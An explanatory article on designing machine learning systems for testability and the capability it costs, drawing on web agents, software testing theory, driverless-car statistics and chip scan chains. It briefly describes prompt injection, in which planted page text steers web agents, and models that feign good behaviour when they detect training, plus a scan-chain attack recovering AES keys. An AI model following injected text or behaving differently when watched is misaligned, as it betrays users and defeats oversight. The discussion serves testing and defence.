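# Designing Machine Learning Systems for Testability, and What It Costs in Capability

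## What makes a machine learning system testable, and what can that cost?

Testability is how easily and confidently testers can determine whether a system behaves as required. It depends on the system's design as well as the testers' skill. Faults that a tester could find in an afternoon in one program may emerge only after years of use in another that does the same job. Designers of chips and conventional software have built for testability for decades. Builders of machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer, must also decide whether to do so. A system designed to be easier to test may complete fewer tasks, run more slowly, handle a narrower range of requests or take more work to build. Its capability cost is what it gives up compared with the best unrestricted design.

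### Two designs for one web assistant

Some AI assistants carry out tasks on websites, such as reordering a product or updating a forum profile. Many of them follow a pattern called ReAct, in which a language model looks at the current page, picks one action, sees the result and picks the next. Nobody can list the assistant's actions in advance, because each choice depends on what the previous page contained. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a more restricted assistant, Baya. In their approach, called compile-then-execute, the language model writes a complete Python program from the user's request and a catalogue of permitted website operations, without seeing any live page. The program then runs on the real site. Text from the site can fill the program's variables and select among its existing branches, but it cannot add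 an operation.

The purpose was security. Attackers plant instructions in web pages, and an assistant that chooses its next step while reading such a page may follow them. The design also helps testers, because a person can read the finished program, or check it against a policy, before it acts on the site, whereas a ReAct assistant has no plan to examine beforehand. Baya also writes tests for each program and runs them on mocks, which return prepared answers in place of the live website. One such test feeds the program an error message and checks that the program stops and reports the error.

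Chow and colleagues ran both designs on 581 tasks from a benchmark of self-hosted websites: a shop, its administration panel, a code-hosting site and a forum. One ReAct agent had only a browser, and another also had the same documentation of website operations as Baya. Success rates are averages over three language models.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Seconds per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
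| Baya | 77.8% | 327 | $0.70 |
| ReAct, browser and catalogue | 66.7% | 87 | $0.34 |
| ReAct, browser only | 55.1% | 60 | $0.16 |

The more testable assistant completed more tasks than either rival, but it took nearly four times as long as the better rival and cost twice as much.

### What a tester needs from a design

Controllability is how easily a tester can put a system into a chosen state or give it a chosen input. Observability is how easily a tester can see what the system did and the internal state that led to it. Both ideas came to software from hardware, as *Testability of Software Components* recounts. Chip makers, for example, add scan chains, extra circuitry that lets a tester set and read a chip's internal memory cells. Software engineers still teach the definitions in Robert Binder's 1994 article on design for testability. TU Delft's *Controllability and Observability* presents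 a version in which both properties determine how much work it takes to set up and run a test. Controllability also determines how far the tester can make each feature respond, and observability how far the tester can confirm that the response was correct.

Guglielmo, Mariani and Denaro, in *Measuring Software Testability via Automatically Generated Test Cases*, use a toy program to show the difference between controllability and observability. The program stores a number and should report −1 whenever that number is negative, but the researchers planted a fault that made it report 1 instead. To expose the fault, a tester has to make the stored number negative, and the only way to do that is to set a mode to exactly 10, push a scale above a million, supply a negative sensor reading, and then trigger an update. An automatic test generator consistently failed to find this sequence. The obstacle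 was controllability, since the generator reached the fault easily once the researchers added a function that sets the number directly. For a second planted fault, which garbled a figure on its way to the screen, the obstacle was observability. The generator ran the faulty line without trouble, but the wrong figure went only to the display, where its tests could not check it.

Guglielmo and colleagues measured this by planting many faults and comparing how many the test generator caught in the original program with how many it could reach when given direct access to the internals. A large gap suggests that the program's design makes faults hard to detect. On 598 methods from three large Java projects, the measure explained some of the variation in the complexity of developers' own tests that code size and structure did not explain.

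Testability also depends on decomposability and the availability of a specification, both listed in *Test of Object-oriented Programs*, a set of lecture slides. Decomposability means that testers can break a program into parts and test each alone. A specification defines correct behaviour. It is one form of test oracle, which is anything used to decide whether an output is correct. A reference answer or a human or automated judge can also serve as an oracle. Without an oracle, a tester can run the system but can't tell whether its outputs are correct. Elaine Weyuker made this point in a 1982 paper on what she called non-testable programs, for which either no oracle exists or working out the right answer is too hard to be practical.

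Engineers have begun to apply the same scheme to agents built on language models. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), a collaboration between BMW and Amazon Web Services, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues record a trace of each step for observability, replace the live model with prepared responses for controllability, and use assertions as the oracle. This makes the tests repeatable and automatic. However, a test that replaces the model checks the code around it but not the model's own judgement.

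### Why a trained model resists ordinary testing

A trained model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that perform arithmetic on an input. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs score well. In the later stages of training ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers train the model on examples of ideal responses, then have it write its own responses, rate them with a mixture of reward signals, and adjust the parameters to favour the higher-rated ones. Nobody writes down the rule that turns a question into an answer. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, the report of a US workshop, call this a new programming paradigm and list the features that make established test methods ineffective, including tight coupling between parts, built-in randomness and specifications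 that are hard to define.

Missing specifications are the most fundamental of these problems. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from the information needed to verify a solution. For most tasks people give to language models, both are ambiguous, partly because people write them in ordinary language. For example, the request "Summarise these reviews fairly" is easy to understand but too vague to test a summary against.

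The input space is also enormous, with about 10<sup>470</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. Conventional programs accept vast numbers of inputs too, but a programmer can see from the code which inputs follow the same branch and test one or two from each group. A tester can't identify such groups by looking at a model's parameters, and the model may treat two prompts differently even if they differ only by a comma.

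Testing also requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct, and this is hard to define for AI agents. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a query to an agent often has a range of acceptable answers, and that what is acceptable may depend on whether a product manager or an engineer asked. Because of randomness, a test can also pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody changed the system. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is sufficient, and they call for a theory that extends controllability and observability to agents.

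Benchmark builders work around the oracle problem by writing a scoring program, which may replay a reference solution and compare the result with the agent's. This program acts as the oracle, and it can have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) observes that the oracle is the one part of a benchmark that the benchmark does not test. The study planted seven kinds of defect in an oracle, including one that made it pass everything, to find out whether an audit would catch a bad oracle. Benchmark builders also tend to keep the tasks that they can score. Chow and colleagues dropped vaguely worded tasks and tasks whose outcome they could not evaluate, so their 77.8% applies only to the part of the work for which an oracle exists.

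Finally, the parts of a learned system depend on each other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model uses a hundred input signals. If one signal shifts, retraining may change the weights of the other ninety-nine, so a test passed last month is weak evidence that the new version works. Using separate models does not always help. When a system combines the outputs of several models, improving one can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining errors now coincide with those of the others.

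OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it within days. Automated evaluations had generally looked good, and so had a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the company had no launch evaluation to serve as an oracle for it.

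Dividing a system into named components does not remove these dependencies. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Rasa, a commercial-grade dialogue system, and counts 23 models in 15 machine learning components, with 230 instances of interaction between components. Rasa's existing tests covered few of those interactions. Developers can also combine the components in far more configurations than anyone tests.

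### Testing, verification and validation

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal from the US standards agency, distinguishes testing, verification and validation, terms that people often use interchangeably. Testing is a method that uses a fixed, repeatable procedure to measure a characteristic, such as the share of a question set that a model answers correctly. Testing a trained model samples its behaviour, which gives little certainty about untried inputs. Verification is the goal of showing that a system meets its specification. Tests can contribute to it, but the strongest form, formal verification, is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Validation aims to show that the system suits its real purpose, which requires knowledge of the users and their circumstances.

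Baya illustrates all three. The 581 benchmark tasks are a test. A proof that no generated program can call an operation outside the catalogue would be verification. Validation would check whether shoppers end up with the goods they wanted. An assistant could satisfy the proof and still fail validation, because a dishonest seller's product text might lead it to buy a counterfeit using only permitted operations. Chow and colleagues state that Baya's guarantees do not cover that kind of manipulation.

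NIST considers formal verification of large models generally infeasible, which is one reason to put checkable structure around the model. The vocabulary is also still unsettled. In its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, NIST again asked for comments on how to define these terms for AI.

### Four kinds of capability cost

The drawback people usually have in mind is lower task success, and Baya's average doesn't show all of it. Across twelve combinations of language model and website, Baya beat the ReAct agent with the catalogue in eight, tied in one and lost in three, all on the shop or its administration panel. Chow and colleagues explain that some tasks are simpler on the page. A person reorders an item by opening the order history and clicking one button. Through the catalogue, the program has to look up the customer, find the order, create a cart,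 add the item, supply shipping and billing details and submit, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Testability can also make a system slower or more expensive to run. Baya takes minutes longer and costs cents more because it searches the catalogue, writes a program and tests it before the first action. Reusing programs for common errands could reduce this overhead, but the measurements cover only newly written programs.

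Designing for testability can also narrow the range of tasks a system can handle. Baya cannot accept "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the program must be written before anyone opens the email that contains the steps. An earlier analysis of the benchmark found no tasks of this type, so the 77.8% figure does not reflect this limitation, although such tasks are common in real inboxes. Chow and colleagues themselves recommend ReAct for exploratory tasks, sites that change often and errands that involve many sites.

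Finally, this design required considerable engineering effort. The researchers assembled the catalogue by hand for each website. The code-hosting site offered 1,028 operations with patchy documentation. The forum offered only 16, enough for a third of its tasks, so the team had to script the rest through a browser. They also had to record rules that the documentation omitted. For example, the shop's documentation describes product options as optional, but adding a shirt to the cart fails without a size and colour. Someone must also keep all this up to date as the sites change, and the $0.70 figure doesn't include any of this labour.

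### Measuring the loss

A simple measure for any of the scores is the relative loss,

L = (U − T) / U

where T is the score of the testable design and U is the score of the best unrestricted design at equal compute. A value of 0.10 means that the testable design gives up a tenth of what was achievable. A negative value means that the restriction improved performance.

The value of L depends on which agent is chosen to supply U. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model, Baya completed 78.7% of the tasks on the shop's administration panel. The browser-only agent completed 70.7%, which gives L = −0.11, a gain. The agent with both browser and catalogue completed 89.3%, which gives L = 0.12, a loss. A company that already has a catalogue should compare Baya with the agent that can use both. A company without one could use the browser-only agent immediately, so it should compare Baya with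 that agent and count the labour of building the catalogue against Baya.

Neither agent is the best unrestricted design, either. The researchers built both as simple versions for comparison, and did not run OpAgent, a reactive agent that they credit with state-of-the-art results on the original version of the benchmark. Baya also used enough compute per run for the ReAct agent with the catalogue to try each task twice. If that agent's failures were pure chance and an oracle picked out the successful attempt, a second try would raise its score from 66.7% to about 89%. The true figure would be lower because real failures tend to recur on the same tasks. Still, the possible gain is larger than Baya's lead.

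The mix of tasks matters as much. Baya's advantage was greatest on the forum, at roughly 40 points or more with every model. When the averages are recalculated from the site-by-site scores without the forum, Baya with GPT-5.6 Luna falls behind the ReAct agent with the catalogue, at about 71% against 76%. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two tie at about 77%. Baya keeps a clear lead only with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 81% against 64%.

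Relative loss can also make a serious decline look small when the baseline is high. On the administration panel, the drop from 89.3% to 78.7% is a relative loss of 12% in completed tasks, but the share of failed tasks doubles, from 10.7% to 21.3%. A shop owner who has to find and repair each failure by hand would have twice as much of that work to do.

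## Why not keep the most capable design and test it more?

More testing works well for common failures. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant fails one task in ten or one in a hundred can keep the most capable design, run a few thousand tasks and count the failures. Rare failures are harder to measure, because a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. Confirming the failure rates that people expect of cars and aircraft would take more tests than anyone can run.

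### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that no trial affects the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After such a run, a tester can reject every value of p that would have given it less than a 5% chance. The largest value left satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

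p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the web assistant Baya had completed all 581 of its benchmark tasks, its true failure rate could still have been as high as one task in 194. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

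Aircraft makers work to targets of around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli observed that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

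The rule also assumes that each kind of input appears in the trials as often as it will in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the proportions will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, its true accuracy is 90.7%. Test cases picked to cover every kind of situation are useful for finding faults, but the tester can estimate a failure rate from them only after weighting them by how often each situation occurs. Even a representative set can become outdated if conditions change once the system is in use.

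An average can also hide poor performance for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss no more than one person in 100 million on a railway track. It could roughly meet that target overall while missing dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Checking the target separately for each group would take 300 million trials per group, all without a miss.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

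In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, estimates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no more dangerous. That distance is three divided by the 2013 death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

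This is the minimum, because a single death raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, again at 95% confidence.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
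|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% better at avoiding deaths, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

One objection is that 100 cars is a small fleet. An engineer in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, which is the distance RAND says is needed to measure the death rate to within 20%.

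Large fleets have since produced some of this evidence. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. The company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. That distance almost equals RAND's minimum for deaths. However, the minimum applies only to a record with no deaths, and showing a 20% improvement would take about forty times as many miles. Crashes of all kinds are common enough to measure much sooner. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

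So testing by volume can work for driverless cars, at least for the more common kinds of harm. But most of the evidence from a fleet of that size comes after release, while passengers and other road users bear the risk. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could show before release, and concluded that test driving could not provide enough evidence about deaths.

### Testing and fixing

Testing also reveals faults that developers can repair. Reliability growth models use past failures to predict how reliable a program will become as repairs continue. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 repairs, but testers would have to wait hundreds of thousands of years for the 23rd bug to appear.

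Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that further testing improves reliability more and more slowly because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures when that average reached 289 time units, and 70 times the average when it reached 1,054. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

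A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long run without failures. This matters more for a trained model than for ordinary code, because retraining to correct one behaviour may change others.

The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six of them can interact to cause a problem, the essay counts a trillion places where one could occur. Counting each group of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one at a time. A commenter replied that real failures are usually simpler, such as mistaking a woman walking a bicycle for one riding it. Another pointed out that large technology companies build valuable software by fixing bugs as they appear. The essay's author agreed, but noted that many bugs are acceptable in those products because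 they rarely kill anyone. Test-and-fix therefore suits products whose users can tolerate the remaining failures.

### What a clean record can support

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

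t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half, so a billion hours without failure gives only an even chance of a billion more. Anyone who claims more than the test record supports must rely on a strong belief from outside that record and justify it.

The developer's track record is one possible source of evidence, but a weak one. If a method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. Other sources include a simple design, small changes to a trusted predecessor and mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini judged in 1993 that even a combination of these could not establish the highest levels of reliability for complex software. In a mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that RAND's report cites neither their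 1993 paper nor Butler and Finelli's.

The limit depends on how often a system takes inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that a controller that takes ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. A system that takes one input a month, but can be tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days. The target is a rate per hour, so a system that makes fewer decisions can have a higher failure rate per decision and still meet it. They cautioned that such slow systems are not usually considered real-time systems, which were the subject of their study, and that checking each answer may take longer than producing it.

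*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) is more hopeful. It argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 reflects both views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

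### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

Testers can also use a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave by choosing inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. A single failure disproves a claim of safety, and a red team may find one in hours where random sampling would take years. Developers can then train the model on the inputs that made it fail, a method called adversarial training.

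A red-team search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the rule of three does not apply when the inputs are not drawn from real use. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists several ways the search could miss dangerous behaviour. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, and attackers may spend more effort than it did. A sufficiently capable model might also behave well whenever it detects signs that it is in training.

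Importance sampling lets a tester estimate a failure rate from tests that deliberately overrepresent dangerous situations. If a tester presents a dangerous situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but only if the tester already knows which situations are dangerous, because kinds of failure that nobody anticipated get no extra trials.

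The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without finding any input that causes one. In its example, a detector flags an output only if the output scores too high on all 20 measures. Researchers look inside the model for the features that raise each score. If each feature is active on one input in 100, the estimated chance of all 20 being active together is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is far too small to measure by sampling. One version of the method approximates the spread of values in each layer of the network with a bell curve, uses that curve to calculate the next layer's, and finally calculates the probability that the detector will flag an output.

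In experiments, this approach did not beat importance sampling. It also requires a detector that recognizes catastrophic outputs, a demanding kind of test oracle that the researchers do not yet know how to build. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the features occur independently. If all 20 always appeared together, the chance would be one in 100.

### How structure changes the sum

A design can reduce the amount of testing needed by dividing a safety function between two channels, so that harm follows only if both fail. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 trials. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million trials. Demonstrating that rate on the whole system would take 300 million trials without a failure, but demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 takes only 30,000 per channel. A tester who can run each channel separately, and has good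 reason to believe they fail independently, can replace 300 million trials with 60,000.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel. The joint failure rate is then 1% of one in 10,000, or about one in a million. This is a hundred times worse, although testing each channel alone would give the same results as before. Halving the failures that the channels do not share would barely reduce the joint rate, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

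The channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others for any program. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails independently on 1% of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 trials, and both fail together once in a million, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all inputs.

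John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, a typical pair would fail together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence would imply, and the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments showed that combining separate versions was still more reliable than using a single program, but by much less than if failures were independent.

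Testers also can't easily establish that a particular pair of channels is independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. Experiments can expose strong dependence between channels but can't rule out weak dependence that still matters at very low failure rates, so engineers have to argue for independence largely from how the channels are built.

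AI developers face this problem when they combine several imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each have a one in ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

Dung and Mai then compare seven safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Their analysis is exploratory and rests on argument, not measured failures. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into current training methods, and all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, they could all fail if a model learned early on to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer proved no easier than producing one.

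Two other proposals avoid most of these shared weaknesses, but with a large loss of capability. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities from smaller tasks, and a person has to divide up the work each time.

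## How did chip and software designers pay for testability?

Making a chip testable mainly requires extra silicon. A typical design gives up about 10% in area and 5% in speed, and its tests then detect nearly every fault they target. Software designers add extra code to make programs testable, but they have much weaker evidence of how much it helps.

### Why hidden memory makes a chip hard to test

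A digital chip consists of logic gates, which combine 0s and 1s, and flip-flops, which each store one 0 or 1 until the next tick of the chip's clock. If a circuit has only gates, its outputs depend only on its present inputs, so a tester can check it from the pins. Flip-flops make this much harder, because the outputs also depend on stored values that the tester cannot set or read directly. The tester has to find a sequence of ordinary inputs that puts the right values into the flip-flops, and then another that brings the result out to a pin.

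Testing a large circuit with every combination of inputs and stored values is impractical. *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach* (Lam, 1982) gives the number of test patterns needed as 2<sup>m+n</sup> for a circuit with m inputs and n storage elements. With 40 inputs and 140 storage elements, that is 2<sup>180</sup> patterns, which would take more than 10<sup>39</sup> years at ten million patterns a second.

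Testers therefore look for particular faults. A fault model is a list of ways a circuit can go wrong. In the standard model, each fault is a single wire stuck at 0 or 1. For each fault, a program searches for inputs that make the faulty circuit's output differ from a good one's. Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that the resulting tests detect.

Hidden memory also makes this search harder. On a circuit with 2,781 gates, 179 flip-flops and 4,603 possible stuck-at faults, the program ran for 5,533 seconds and reached only 70.0% fault coverage (Agrawal and Bushnell, 2001, *Design for Testability (DFT)*).

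### A scan chain, step by step

A scan chain lets the tester set and read every flip-flop through a few pins. The designer places a switch, called a multiplexer, in front of each flip-flop. In normal mode, the switch passes on the signal from the chip's logic. In test mode, it passes on the value of the previous flip-flop in the chain, so the stored bits move one place at each clock tick.

*Power-Aware Testing and Test Strategies for Low Power Devices* (Girard, Nicolici and Wen, 2012) works through an example of loading the pattern 0101 into four flip-flops.

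| Clock tick | Mode | Flip-flop 1 | Flip-flop 2 | Flip-flop 3 | Flip-flop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Test | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| 3 | Test | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 4 | Test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four ticks shift the pattern in. For the fifth, the tester switches the chip to normal mode, and the flip-flops store the logic's output for 0101, which here is 1111. The last four ticks shift this result out through flip-flop 4 while zeros fill in behind it. The tester then compares the four bits with the values expected from a fault-free circuit. If a stuck wire had made flip-flop 3 store a 0 at the fifth tick, the tester would have read 1, 0, 1, 1. In practice, the tester shifts in the next pattern instead of zeros,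 so loading and unloading happen at the same time.

The search program can treat every flip-flop as both an input and an output, so it no longer has to find long input sequences. When all 179 flip-flops in Agrawal and Bushnell's circuit were in a chain, the program took 5 seconds and coverage rose to 99.1%.

The tests themselves became longer. With n patterns and f flip-flops, each pattern takes f ticks to load and one to run, and the last result takes another f to unload. Checking the chain itself adds f + 4 ticks, which makes the total

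(n + 2)f + n + 4

With 585 patterns and 179 flip-flops, the scan test takes 105,662 ticks, compared with 414 for the weaker tests without scan. At ten million ticks a second, the scan test takes about a hundredth of a second. On larger chips, designers split the flip-flops among several chains and load them in parallel. Girard and colleagues cite a 16-core Sun Microsystems processor with 1.35 million flip-flops, all in scan chains.

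### The price in area, speed and power

Agrawal and Bushnell estimate that a scan chain enlarges each flip-flop from 10 gates to 14. The overhead for the whole chip depends on how much of it is flip-flops. It is 15.7% for a circuit with 179 flip-flops, but 6.7% for a design with 100,000 gates and 2,000 flip-flops. The chip also slows down, because signals must pass through the added multiplexers in normal use.

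When the designers of a 2,000-gate chip chained its flip-flops block by block, the area grew by 16.9% and the clock ran 13% slower. A chain that followed the best physical layout reduced the area increase to 11.9% and the slowdown to 9% without making the chip any harder to test.

IBM developed a stricter form called level-sensitive scan design. *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) describes its two rules: storage elements must be able to form a chain, and the circuit must work correctly however long its signals take to rise, fall or travel along a wire. Lam puts the usual overhead at 4% to 20% of gates, but reports that a Texas Instruments processor component used in a B-52 bomber's computer needed only 2.7% more gates when engineers redesigned it under these rules. The engineers found no significant loss of speed. They also found that no test could detect 171 of the 7,046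 stuck-at faults. Of these, 126 were in redundant logic, and removing it brought fault coverage to 99.35%.

Testing also uses more power than normal operation, because scan patterns make far more of the circuit switch at once. Girard and colleagues cite one chip in which 15–20% of the circuit switched in normal use and 35–40% under test, and another that drew up to 3.8 times its normal power. The extra heat can damage a chip. A sudden demand for current can also lower the supply voltage and slow the gates, so a good chip fails the test and the manufacturer throws it away.

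Engineers can avoid this by running the test more slowly or testing one part of the chip at a time. Many bits in a test pattern also have no bearing on the fault it targets, and filling these with runs of identical values reduces switching without extra circuitry. However, random values would catch some other faults by chance, so the tester may need more patterns when the values are identical.

### Self-test and boundary scan

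A chip with built-in self-test generates its own test patterns and compresses the responses into a short signature, which should match that of a good chip. According to NASA's guide to custom chips for space missions, one such scheme can cut the volume of test data by a factor of 100. A device can also test itself after it leaves the factory, which is useful in cars, aircraft and medical equipment.

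The test patterns are close to random, and random patterns rarely detect some faults. Sun, Millican and Agrawal, in *Survey of Test Point Insertion for Logic Built-in Self-test*, give the example of an AND gate with 32 inputs, which outputs a 1 only if every input is 1. Random patterns produce that input about once in 4.3 billion tries, and until they do, nobody can tell whether the output is stuck at 0.

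Designers can add test points, extra gates that force or expose a signal deep in the circuit. In one case that Sun and colleagues cite, self-test increased chip area by 2.68%, and test points made up 43% of the increase. In *Application of deterministic logic BIST on industrial circuits*, Kiefer, Vranken and colleagues altered selected bits of the random test patterns instead of changing the circuit under test. They detected every modelled fault in circuits of up to 100,000 gates, typically with 5–15% more area. But *Logic BIST* (2015) reports that many chip vendors were reluctant to use self-test, because heavy switching caused irrelevant failures and some designs did not reach sufficient coverage.

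Boundary scan places a scan cell beside each pin of a chip so that a tester can check the connections between chips on a circuit board. The industry standard for it adds four or five pins. In an example from NASA's guide, it takes 868 gates on a 10,000-gate design, or about 8%. NASA acknowledges that this can seem not worthwhile for a single chip, but expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks once designers count every stage of assembly and maintenance.

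### Why manufacturers accepted the cost

The later a defective chip is found, the more it costs to deal with. *Faults, Testing & Test Generation*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example whose figures imply 100,000 chips. If 5% are defective, repairs cost $1 million when the chips are on circuit boards and $5 million when they are in complete systems. If 0.1% are defective, the costs are $20,000 and $100,000.

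Testing was also already a large expense. *Test Economics*, another lecture, puts it at over 30% of total cost for complex systems, and Girard and colleagues put it at up to 40%. Scan adds silicon but makes tests far cheaper to devise, and design software can insert the chains automatically. In a cost example from Design & Reuse, a trade site, 5% of extra test circuitry adds $1 million to a silicon bill of $20 million. The site advises designers to use more computer time instead of more chip area wherever they can, except for scan chains, which it says have no realistic alternative.

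The chip industry adopted design for testability without a precise account of its costs and benefits. Twenty years after IBM's paper, Wei, Nag and colleagues wrote in *To DFT or not to DFT?* (1997) that the relationship between the two was still far from well understood. *Economic evaluation of design-for-test alternatives for microelectronics products* (2002) later modeled the costs and found that combining scan with self-test lowered them overall, in most cases by enough to justify the extra design work and a slight loss of performance.

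### Test access as a security hole

Anyone who can connect to a scan chain can read its contents. *Secure Scan*, by Yang, Wu and Karri, describes how people used the test ports of satellite television receivers to read secret keys, which let them watch channels they had not paid for.

An attacker can use the scan chain to recover a chip's secret key even if the key is not stored in the chain. Yang and colleagues showed this for a chip that encrypts data with AES, a standard cipher that scrambles each block in ten rounds. The attacker feeds in a chosen block, runs the chip in normal mode for one clock tick, then switches to test mode and reads the intermediate result. Without the scan chain, the attacker would see only the output of all ten rounds. By comparing the intermediate results for slightly different blocks, the attacker can work out which bits in the chain belong to the cipher, and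 then recover the key one byte at a time. The attack needs about 540 chosen blocks on average.

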